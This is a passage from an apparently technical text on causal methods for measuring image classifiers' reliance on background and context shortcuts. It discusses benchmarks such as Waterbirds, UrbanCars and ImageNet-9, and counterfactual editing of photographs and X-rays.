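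They calculate the network's scores twice. The first time, they run it normally. The second time, they replace the visual features of the two objects with zeros or with average features from the training set, but keep the scene and the objects' names. The difference is

total direct effect = Y_x(u) − Y_{x̄,z}(u),

where u is the image, x the objects' real features, x̄ the blank ones, and z the names that the network worked out from x. The context is the same in both terms, so what it contributes on its own cancels. The total effect is Y_x(u) − Y_x̄(u), where the names are allowed to change along with the blank features.

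*Contextual Debiasing for Visual Recognition With Causal Mechanisms* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to multi-label classification, where the classifier names everything it recognises in a picture. Its causal model relates the object's representation, the context and the prediction. The method intervenes to deal with confounding, then uses a total direct effect to get a prediction free of contextual bias.

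In *Prototype-based Causal Intervention for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Li, Mao and colleagues write that multi-label classifiers still rely critically on spurious correlations. They object that many causal methods need boxes around the objects, which real datasets rarely have. Their method approximates backdoor adjustment using only labels for whole images.

To see how the total direct effect differs from the direct effect of context, we can split a class's score into parts, as Peng and colleagues do for CLIP. Leaving out a remainder, the score for object o in context c is

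S(o, c) = a(o) + b(c) + r(o, c),

where a is what the object contributes, b what the context contributes, and r an extra amount for the combination. If we subtract the score of the context alone, b(c), we get

total direct effect of the object = a(o) + r(o, c).

If we instead keep the object and replace context c′ with c, we get

direct effect of the context = b(c) − b(c′) + r(o, c) − r(o, c′).

Suppose a duck adds 3 to the "waterbird" score, water adds 2, and a duck on water adds another 1. The score is 6, and subtracting the 2 for water gives a total direct effect of 4. Land adds −1, with no extra amount for a duck on land, so the score there is 2, and subtracting the −1 gives a total direct effect of 3. Changing land to water therefore raises the original score by 4 and still raises the total direct effect by 1.

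The subtraction therefore reduces the influence of context in this example without removing it. Peng and colleagues deliberately keep the combined part because they consider it useful evidence when object and scene really go together. Someone who wants a classifier to ignore the context would count that part as a shortcut too. Peng and colleagues also have to estimate the context's own score, which they do by giving more weight to image patches that look unlike any of the classes. They multiply this score by an adjustable coefficient before subtracting it.

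*Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) describes almost the same subtraction under another name. The task is to recognise a person's emotion from the person and the surroundings. Let c be the context and e a representation that combines person and context, with c* and e* as their blank values. The three effects are

total effect = Y(c, e) − Y(c*, e*)

natural direct effect = Y(c, e*) − Y(c*, e*)

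total indirect effect = Y(c, e) − Y(c, e*).

The method subtracts the natural direct effect, which is the effect of the context by itself, from the total effect. The remainder is again the full score minus the score from context alone. This paper calls the remainder an "indirect" effect, while Tang and colleagues would call it "direct", because the two papers use different causal graphs. To interpret a published effect, a reader has to check what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

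### Several contexts at once

Most tests change one part of the context and leave the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when there are two shortcuts. Each picture has a car in the middle, a background, and a second object on the right. The classifier has to label the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the second object may be a fire hydrant or a cow.

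In the training set, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of pictures. The two matches are independent within each class, so both contexts match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The appendix to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 8,000 training images, so only about 20 show a car with two mismatched contexts. The test set contains each combination equally often.

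Li and colleagues calculated accuracy with each combination of car, background and second object weighted by its frequency in the training set. They then measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the second object, or both didn't match the car. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 97.6% on the first measure. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points when only the second object was, and 69.2 points when both were, which is far more than the sum of the two separate drops.

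A simple scoring rule can produce this pattern. Suppose the car adds 2 points for the correct class, and each context adds 1.5 if it matches and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. The total is 5 with two matches, 2 with one and −1 with none, so the classifier is wrong only when neither context matches. A test that changed the background but kept the fire hydrant would find no change in the predicted class.

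Accuracy falls by 69.2 points to 28.4%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the two contexts must be biasing the classifier towards the wrong class, not just making the car harder to recognise.

Reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on the other, which Li and colleagues compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. One method they tested, SUBG, evens out the sizes of the groups in the training set by leaving out images from the larger ones, which requires context labels for every training image. The table gives accuracy on the usual mix, followed by the change in percentage points for each kind of mismatch.

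| Training | Usual mix | Background | Second object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG, background known | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, second object known | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, both known | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

In the second row, the loss from a mismatched second object more than tripled with SUBG, so an analyst who tested only the background would wrongly conclude that SUBG had solved the problem. When Li and colleagues gave SUBG both kinds of label, it reduced both losses, but its accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%. The fall is probably because making all eight groups as small as the smallest would leave only about 80 training images.

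Some methods try to infer the shortcut from mistakes that a network makes early in training, so that nobody has to label the contexts. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long that network had been trained. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. When JTT, one of these methods, used the network after one pass, the background loss shrank to 8.1 points but the loss for the second object grew to 13.3. When it used the network after two passes, the background loss was 23.3 points and the loss for the second object was 5.3.

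The trade-off is common but not inevitable. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, slightly reduced both losses. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines their predictions. It nearly removed both losses, but its designers have to know in advance which kinds of context to alter.

Peng and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on UrbanCars without training it on the dataset. Plain CLIP was right on 82.0% of cars with matching contexts, 37.2% with a mismatched background and 70.0% with a mismatched second object. The version of their correction that uses written descriptions raised these figures to 89.6%, 48.0% and 78.0%, but the drop in accuracy from a mismatched background only shrank from 44.8 to 41.6 points. The version that takes scenes from the batch reduced the background drop to 42.4 points but increased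 the drop for the second object from 12.0 to 16.8.

A classifier that loses little accuracy when the context is mismatched can still be poor. TBD, an earlier method in the same comparison, lost only 7.2 points with a mismatched background and 5.2 with a mismatched second object, but it was right on just 58.0% of cars with matching contexts. Peng and colleagues average the three figures for each method, so their overall averages leave out cars with two mismatched contexts, where standard training did worst in 2023.

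## Tests that paste objects onto other backgrounds

The most literal way to change the context and keep the object is to cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Researchers call the result a composite. Making a matched pair of composites and testing a classifier on it takes five steps:

1. Mark the pixels that belong to the object. These pixels form its mask.
2. Take other photographs to supply backgrounds, remove the objects in them and fill the holes, either by repeating nearby pixels or with a network trained to complete pictures.
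3. Choose two of these backgrounds by a rule that ignores the object, such as a random draw.
4. Paste the same cut-out onto both, at the same size and in the same position.
5. Run the classifier on both composites and compare its predictions.

The third step makes this an intervention because drawing the background at random removes every arrow into C, including any from the object, and leaves C → X in place. Researchers then have to keep all the composites, because discarding the odd-looking ones would link object and background again through selection.

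A pasted object keeps the effects of its original scene. A duck photographed on a lake may have its legs hidden under water and blue light on its breast, so its cut-out will have no legs and a blue tint even on a land background. Comparing the two composites is still fair because they contain the same cut-out, but the result may differ for a duck photographed standing on grass.

### How Waterbirds was made

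Sagawa and colleagues took their birds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, each labeled with a species name and a mask of the bird. They counted seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They took the backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs, using oceans and natural lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land.

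Pasting removed the influence of the original locations, but matching most training backgrounds to the birds added an arrow from bird to background. The validation and test sets have no such arrow because each type of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. If the test set had used the training proportions, only about 64 waterbirds would have been on land, too few to estimate accuracy for that group precisely.

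Sagawa and colleagues put each test bird on only one of the two backgrounds. Waterbirds therefore measures the average effect of the background but can't show which individual predictions the background changed.

A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training set. Its accuracy was 60.0% on its worst combination. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, the average fell only to 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%.

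### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made composites for a wider range of objects. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, contains ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 450 test images. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a box around the object and identifies which pixels inside belong to it.

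They made backgrounds by covering each object's box with copies of a strip from outside the box. They avoided networks that fill in missing parts of images, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. They then made several versions of the test set.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from another image of the same class |
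| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-FG | cut out | black |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | whole box blacked out | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | whole box covered with strips of background | unchanged |

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Xiao and colleagues measured it for networks trained on all of ImageNet and for networks trained on IN-9L, which contains all the ImageNet pictures from the nine classes.

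| Network | Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
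| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | IN-9L | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |

The same network design can have very different gaps when trained on different datasets. ResNet-50's gap was 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's finer classes or larger size might explain this, but they left the question open. In separate experiments, training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more images made no noticeable difference.

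The test compares Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with Original because pasting itself lowers accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original, but it also scored 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class. Images in both mixed versions have rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background around the object, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes much of the effect of these faults.

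The subtraction can underestimate or overestimate how much a network relies on the background. The class "bird" includes both ostriches and ducks, so a same-class background may still be wrong for a particular bird, and the gap doesn't measure any reliance on these finer matches. But a rough edge makes the object harder to recognise, and a network may use the background more when the object is unclear. The gap could therefore be larger for composites than for intact photographs.

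Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on the original images needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly. They counted the images that the network got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. That count includes errors caused by pasting, which their background gap was designed to exclude. The network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so 35% is probably too high.

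*ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) pastes ImageNet objects onto real scenes and textures, and onto abstract backgrounds such as plain white and random noise. In its supplement, VGG-19, an older network, has an accuracy of 76.3% on unaltered photographs, 65.1% on abstract backgrounds and 60.2% on real ones. The 16.1-point drop from unaltered photographs to real backgrounds includes any accuracy lost to the pasting itself. The 4.9-point difference between abstract and real backgrounds is a cleaner measure of the background's effect, because both involve pasting.

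### Random backgrounds sometimes match

The background gap also understates the effect of a mismatch, because a random background is sometimes the right one. Classifier B, the invented one that uses both bird and background, is right on 98% of birds with a matching background but 79% with random ones, half of which match. Its background gap is

.98 − .79 = .19,

half of the .38 by which changing the background from land to water changes its rate of "waterbird" predictions.

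With k equally common classes of background, a random one matches with probability 1/k. If every kind of mismatch lowers accuracy by the same amount, then

gap = (1 − 1/k) × (accuracy with a match − accuracy with a mismatch).

For nine classes, the gap is 8/9 of the full difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds, so the IN-9L ResNet-50's gap of 14.3 points would imply a full difference of 16.1 points. On Mixed-Next, where the background never matches, the network's accuracy was 18.7 points lower than on Mixed-Same. Some mismatches therefore reduce accuracy more than others, and a benchmark's result depends on which ones it includes.

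### Outlines and unfamiliar combinations

A mask that removes an object can still leave evidence of it. The IN-9L ResNet-50 correctly classified 55.8% of images in which a black silhouette replaced the object, but 34.0% when a black box covered it. Treating the silhouette images as background-only would credit the background with information from the object's shape.

The size of the box also gives a little information about the class. A network trained on objects against black, with no real backgrounds in its training data, scored about 23% on the background-only sets, compared with 11% for random guessing.

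Another objection is that networks weren't trained on pictures of fish on motorways, so they may fail because the picture is unusual and not because they associate motorways with vehicles. If that association causes the errors, the wrong labels should tend towards vehicles.

Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. These are worst cases from a large search, so they don't show how often such errors happen with ordinary backgrounds. But the strangeness of the pasted images alone wouldn't explain why the wrong predictions matched the background.

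Training a network on composites is another way to check the test. A ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand images gains nothing from using the background, so a sound test should give it a gap near zero. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, while a network trained on the same number of original images had a gap of 20.2 points. Mismatched composites therefore aren't inherently harder than matched ones. However, the network trained on Mixed-Rand scored only 73.2% on original photographs, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on originals.

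### Backgrounds at graded distances

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) replaced the choice between matched and random backgrounds with a scale. Its benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes, which allow about 14 million pairings. A network filled the holes left by removing the original objects from the backgrounds. Automatic filling often left parts of the old object or created implausible structures, so people chose the area to remove, repeated the filling when necessary and checked the results.

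The scale measures how different two classes are according to trained classifiers. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, which it uses to calculate that class's score. If u_i and u_j are the lists for classes i and j, their distance is

d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) ÷ (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues averaged standardised distances over ten classifiers. For each background, they then ranked the other classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there. On a background that once contained a hen, another bird therefore has a low rank and a television probably a high one. The scenery itself doesn't enter the calculation.

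The study tested 35 networks on 953,862 composites made with 260 of the backgrounds. The networks ranged from older designs such as ResNet-34 to newer ones such as ConvNeXt V2 and BEiT-3, and included a CLIP model. Every network did worse as the distance increased. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the 25 most distant ranks than on the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

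Two other tests separated the object from the background. For six representative networks, accuracy on cut-out objects against black, white or random noise was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. On backgrounds with the object removed, the same six networks predicted the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the classes were shuffled across the backgrounds.

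### Size, edges and difficult objects

The composites often look implausible. Bersch and colleagues made every object's longer side about half the length of the background's, so a ladybird can be as large as a bus. They also placed objects at random, which can leave a car in the sky. This may lower accuracy for all pairs, but it should affect near and distant pairs alike, because they sampled size, position and brightness without regard to distance.

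They checked this with 18 measured properties of the composites, such as the object's area and the complexity of its outline. None correlated with distance more strongly than .027. The size of the bounding box accounted for about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point fall in accuracy, the largest share of any property. They also measured how abruptly brightness and colour changed at the pasted edge in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Including these measurements barely changed the estimated effect of distance.

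Differences between the objects mattered more. Some cut-outs are hard to recognise on any background, and these may belong to classes distant from most others. When Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each cut-out and each background, as well as for size and position, the fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. The smaller figure is closer to the direct effect of context because it comes from comparing the same cut-out across backgrounds. The fall remained statistically clear for all 35 networks.

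These controls can't rule out that some objects physically blend better with some backgrounds. For example, a cut-out fish keeps its underwater light, which fits another underwater scene better than a kitchen. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this visual fit from the distance between classes.

### Backgrounds that help

The decline is an average, and many individual backgrounds show the opposite trend. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance and accuracy across five networks. The correlation was −.50 or lower for 129 backgrounds. It was positive for 76, meaning that accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the one removed, and it was above .50 for 25 of those 76.

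Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were nature scenes, while roads, rooms and other human settings more often showed little decline or an increase. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest creates stronger expectations than a room, where many kinds of object might appear, but they haven't tested this. Another possibility is that a related object is easier to confuse with the one the background suggests. On a background typical of hens, a network may label another bird a hen, but it is less likely to label a television a hen.

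### Whether the distance is circular

Because the distance between classes comes from the classifiers' own weights, the decline might partly result from how the classifiers calculate their scores. If two classes have similar weights, the same features raise the scores of both, so a background that favours its original class will also favour nearby classes more than distant ones.

Bersch and colleagues first checked whether the result depended on the classifiers that had supplied the weights. Eight of the 35 tested networks had contributed to the scale, and their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average. It fell by 17.2 points for six non-contributing networks from related families and by 13.3 for 21 from other families. They also measured distance on a separate scale for each contributor, using only that network's weights. Contributors other than ResNet-101 lost 11.4 points on their own scales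 and 11.1 on other contributors' scales. ResNet-101 lost 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the others, but the other 34 networks also lost 20.5 points on average on ResNet-101's scale.

They then built new scales from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained on images without labels. They kept these networks fixed and trained a new last layer on each, using ImageNet labels. The resulting scales gave declines of 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points.

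These checks make it unlikely that the original ten classifiers created the steady decline in accuracy. But every distance scale that produced it came from weights trained to tell ImageNet classes apart. When Bersch and colleagues used DINOv2 to measure how similar the pictures in two classes looked, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about two points above where it began. Distances from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline therefore holds for how classifiers separate classes, not for differences in meaning generally, although the paper's subtitle refers to "semantic distance".

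The objection affects what the scale measures more than whether the background matters. If accuracy for the same cut-out changes systematically with the background, the prediction depends on the background, however the researchers ordered the pairs. The researchers also calculated the distances without using the networks' answers on the composites. This avoids the bias in CounterAnimal, where one model's mistakes determined which photographs counted as hard.

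### When the network finds the object but gives another answer

The network sometimes misclassified a picture even though many parts of its representation supported the object's class. Bersch and colleagues studied this in ViT-B/16, which divides each picture into 196 patches, collects information from them in a separate summary representation, and predicts the class from that summary. They applied the last layer to each patch's representation to find out which class that patch would support on its own.

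On a sample of 75,000 composites, the network was right 57.2% of the time. In another 14.1% of composites, which Bersch and colleagues call "found-but-lost", it was wrong even though at least 20 patches supported the correct class. The correct class was in the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and usually ranked second. In the remaining 28.7% of composites, few or no patches supported the correct class. These failures to detect the object accounted for most of the extra errors at greater distances.

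In found-but-lost cases, the patches increasingly supported the object through the last layers, but the summary moved away from it at the final step. Bersch and colleagues read this as a failure to combine the evidence. But part of this pattern follows from how they chose the cases. They included only cases with wrong final answers, so the summary had to favour the wrong class at the end.

They also tried replacing the network's first choice with its second when the two scores were close, the two classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second choice formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,705 answers and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. However, they had tuned the rule on the same images, and the gain for four other networks was only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The result shows that the network often contained the information needed for the correct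 answer, but it doesn't show why that information was lost. Testing the cause would require changing the representation.

### Comparing changes to object and background

A large effect from changing the background is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of changing the object. In *Measuring What Matters*, Thomas, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) combine the two effects in a Causal Reliance Score. Their networks mark the cell nuclei in microscope images of tissue, a task called segmentation. The Dice score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

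The networks learned from synthetic images of breast tissue. Thomas and colleagues then tested them on real images of frozen tissue in three versions: raw, with the background's appearance normalised, and with the nuclei blurred as well. They define

object effect = Dice(normalised) − Dice(normalised and blurred)

background effect = Dice(normalised) − Dice(raw)

Causal Reliance Score = object effect ÷,

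where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They tested one network trained only with labels and two that had first learned from unlabelled images, one by filling in hidden patches and the other by comparing altered copies.

| Training | Raw | Normalised | Normalised and blurred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | .023 | .898 | .892 | .0072 |
| Filling in patches first | .249 | .937 | .935 | .0026 |
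| Comparing copies first | .001 | .893 | .889 | .0047 |

For the first network, the score is .0063 ÷ .8753 = .0072. The two changes aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that the background matters over a hundred times as much as the nuclei. Blurring damages the object by an amount the researchers chose, and a stronger blur would raise the score without any change in the network. Normalising the background repairs the image by removing a mismatch with the training data.

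Normalising may also do more than change the background. All three networks scored higher on the normalised images of real tissue than on new synthetic images like those they had trained on, where their Dice scores were between .865 and .875. The normalised images may be easier, but if the procedure uses the correct mask to decide which pixels to leave unchanged, the edges between changed and unchanged pixels could also reveal the outlines of the nuclei.

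It is also hard to rank networks by this score. Thomas and colleagues mark lower values as better, but a network that ignored the background would have a background effect of zero and therefore an enormous score. They warn that the score depends on the chosen changes, and that their results aren't strong evidence of reliance on the nuclei. Reporting the two effects separately would avoid the division. For composites, a fairer comparison would swap in another bird on the same background and, separately, another background behind the same bird.

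### Pasting during training

Developers can also use pasting to change what a network learns. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a method called AutoBackSwap. It trains a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, then trains the classifier on new combinations of object and background. For Waterbirds, the small network needed rough masks for only 287 images.

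Roder and Schweighofer removed every picture with a mismatched bird and background from the Waterbirds training set. Standard training then gave 33.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. AutoBackSwap reached about 92%, 13.1 points above the next best method, which had exact masks for every training image. Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model, scored 70.6% without any training on the dataset when prompted to ignore the background.

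The Waterbirds test images are composites too, so AutoBackSwap may have benefited from training on pasted birds. But it also had the best result in nine of twelve comparisons on Spawrious, where an image generator made each dog and its background together. That count excludes general models that hadn't been trained on the dataset.

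## Tests that edit, generate or retake the image

Pasting can put a dog on a different lawn, but it can't darken the dog's fur or take a pacemaker out of a chest X-ray. For changes like these, researchers use programs that redraw the picture. An early example, Sauer and Geiger's counterfactual generative networks (2021), built pictures from an object's shape, its texture and a background, each controlled separately. Newer programs edit an existing photograph by following a written instruction.

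### Editing a picture by degrees

Many of these editors are diffusion models, which are trained to predict the random noise that has been added to a picture. Subtracting the predicted noise leaves a cleaner picture. To edit a photograph, the model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the photograph and the instruction.

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the 2026 version of their cats-and-dogs paper, vary how strongly the editor follows the instruction. At each step, the editor predicts the noise with and without the instruction and combines the two predictions:

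noise estimate = e(z, none) + s · [e(z, text) − e(z, none)].

Here z is the partly cleaned picture, e is the model's prediction, and s is the guidance scale. If the prediction for one value is 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it, the estimate is 0.3 at s = 1 and 0.7 at s = 5. A higher scale therefore pushes the picture further toward the instruction. A second scale, which Penzel and Denzler keep fixed within a series, controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph.

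One test edits a photograph of a light-furred dog with the instruction "change the fur color to black", raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15. This gives 92 pictures in which the dog gets darker. The dog darkens unevenly, and the change begins at different values of s in different photographs.

### A score for a series of edits

Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on every picture in the series and calculate the "expected property gradient magnitude":

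score = (1/n) Σ_k |slope of Ŷ at picture k|,

where n is the number of pictures. The slope is the change in the prediction per step, estimated from neighbouring pictures. A score of .01 means that the prediction changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between their predictions, which is the size of the causal concept effect for one image.

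A series of pictures can reveal effects that comparing only the first and last would miss. Suppose four pictures give "cat" probabilities of .1, .6, .6 and .1. The first and last probabilities are equal, but the slopes are .5, .25, −.25 and −.5, so the score is .375. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a classifier that estimates age from a face. Turning brown hair grey might raise the estimated age, while turning it fully white might lower it again, because some young people bleach their hair.

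Random fluctuations can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the predictions 10,000 times and recalculate the score after each shuffle. They call the effect significant if the real order's score is unusual among the shuffled scores (p < .01). Predictions that change smoothly usually score lower in their real order than when shuffled, because shuffling puts very different predictions next to each other.

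The test can separate a systematic response from noise, but it doesn't measure the size of the response. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, so even a tiny influence can produce a smooth curve and pass, as the background did in the cats-and-dogs test.

### Fur colour

When Penzel and Denzler darkened the light-furred dog, the scores were .0099 for the unbiased classifier and .0109 and .0110 for the two biased ones, whose training data tied fur colour to class. All three scores were significant, and they were too close to clearly separate the biased classifiers from the unbiased one. The predicted class did separate them, since it changed only for the biased classifiers.

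The score also discards the direction of the change. Darkening the dog moved one biased classifier towards "cat" and the other towards "dog", yet their scores are almost the same.

The score separates the classifiers better over many pictures. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* gives results for all four combinations of animal and fur colour.

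| Pictures and edit | Original mix | Trained on dark cats, light dogs | Trained on light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light dog, darkened | .0099 | .0109 | .0110 |
| All dark cats, lightened | .0015 | .0047 | .0031 |
| All light cats, darkened | .0010 | .0025 | .0041 |
| All light dogs, darkened | .0009 | .0034 | .0030 |
| All dark dogs, lightened | .0011 | .0030 | .0039 |

The scores for whole groups are lower partly because the change begins at different points in different pictures, which flattens the average curve. Some edits also failed. For ten dark cats whose edits Penzel and Denzler checked by eye, the scores were .0064 for the unbiased classifier and .0121 and .0108 for the biased ones.

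They also tested whether their score could predict if the fur edit would change the classifier's output, and compared it with six methods that highlight influential regions of a picture. For the classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs, their score was right 84.27% of the time, and the best of the other methods was right 67.70% of the time. But this comparison favours their score, because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, which already show whether the class changed.

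The effect of an edit can also differ between photographs. In a separate experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained networks to classify faces as young or old and turned a young person's hair grey in one photograph. The edit changed the class predicted by a DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet at 86 of 101 points during training. The same edit to a second person's photograph had very little effect on most networks. Penzel and Denzler suspect that other cues associated with age, such as make-up, mattered more in that picture.

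### The background edit

Darkening the background behind the first dog gave scores of .00060 for the unbiased classifier and .00006 and .00013 for the biased ones, all less than a tenth of the fur scores. But in ten pictures of light-furred dogs, the unbiased classifier's fur score (.0060) was only about twice its background score (.0029).

Even a tenfold difference would be hard to interpret, because a step in fur colour and a step in background brightness have no common unit. Dividing the same edit into twice as many steps would roughly halve the score. Comparing classifiers on the same series of pictures is therefore a safer use of the score than comparing properties.

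For the ten-picture test, Penzel and Denzler used ordinary image processing instead of the image editor. They had told the editor to change the background's brightness and keep the fur colour the same, but in one case it mainly changed the animal, and in another it replaced the animal altogether. The image processing darkened or brightened pixels more the closer they were to the edge of the picture, which assumes that the animal is in the middle. At the strongest settings, the unbiased classifier labelled some of the dogs "cat", perhaps because the darkening had reached the dogs.

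### Coloured patches on skin lesions

An analyst doesn't need a generative editor when the context is simple enough to add by hand. The ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs includes pictures from a study of children's moles, in which researchers stuck large coloured patches next to healthy moles. A classifier can therefore learn to associate the patches with harmless moles.

Penzel and Denzler trained four network designs to distinguish moles from melanoma, a skin cancer. In the biased training set, half of the mole pictures showed a patch, and in the unbiased set, none did. They chose ten melanoma pictures that the networks had classified correctly, blended five patches into each, and gradually turned the patches from invisible to solid. None of these patches had appeared in the training or test data.

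| Network | Unbiased training | Biased training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | .00061 | .00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | .00018 | .00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | .00001 | .00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | .00016 | .00208 |

The score separates the two kinds of training much more clearly here than it did for the single dog. Adding a patch made the first three biased networks classify the melanomas as harmless on average. The biased ViT-B/16 didn't change its average answer, but its score was 13 times that of the unbiased version. An analyst who counted only changes of class could have missed its reliance on patches, and one who used only the score could have misjudged the result for the dog.

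### Removing pacemakers and drains

A pacemaker is much harder to edit out by hand, because someone would have to fill in the anatomy behind it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model instead. Its method, FastDiME, adds noise to an X-ray and then removes the noise step by step. At each step, a separate pacemaker classifier steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.

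FastDiME also limits where the picture can change. Partway through the process, it begins comparing its current estimate of the finished picture with the original, and restores the original everywhere except where the difference is large. An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete new picture at every step to work out the next adjustment. FastDiME uses a quick estimate instead and is up to 20 times faster.

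Weng and colleagues tested whether such edits can measure reliance on a shortcut by training classifiers on data in which the shortcut was more or less strongly associated with the diagnosis. In one training set, all patients with an enlarged heart also had a pacemaker. In the others, 75% or 50% did, where 50% means no association. They then took a balanced set of test pictures, removed the pacemaker from those that had one and added one to the rest. They did the same for three other suspected shortcuts. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence.

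| Label and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | .36 | .15 | .12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | .13 | .07 | .03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler markings | .19 | .10 | .09 |
| Age, smile | .32 | .17 | .14 |

The change grows with the association in every row, which is good evidence that the edits detect the shortcut. The three classifiers in each row received the same edited pictures, so if the edits had only damaged the images, there would be no obvious reason for the classifier with the most biased training to react most.

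However, the average absolute change doesn't fall to zero when the association disappears. It was still .12 for the balanced classifier, whose rises and falls in confidence nearly cancelled. Removing a pacemaker raised that classifier's confidence by .01 on average, but lowered the most biased classifier's by .40. Some of the balanced classifier's changes may be real responses to the pacemaker, which can hide part of the chest, and others may come from unintended changes elsewhere in the image.

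A figure of .12 for a single classifier is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Weng and colleagues could compare theirs with a balanced version because they had trained one themselves. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't, although it could edit an irrelevant detail by the same method and measure how much the predictions change.

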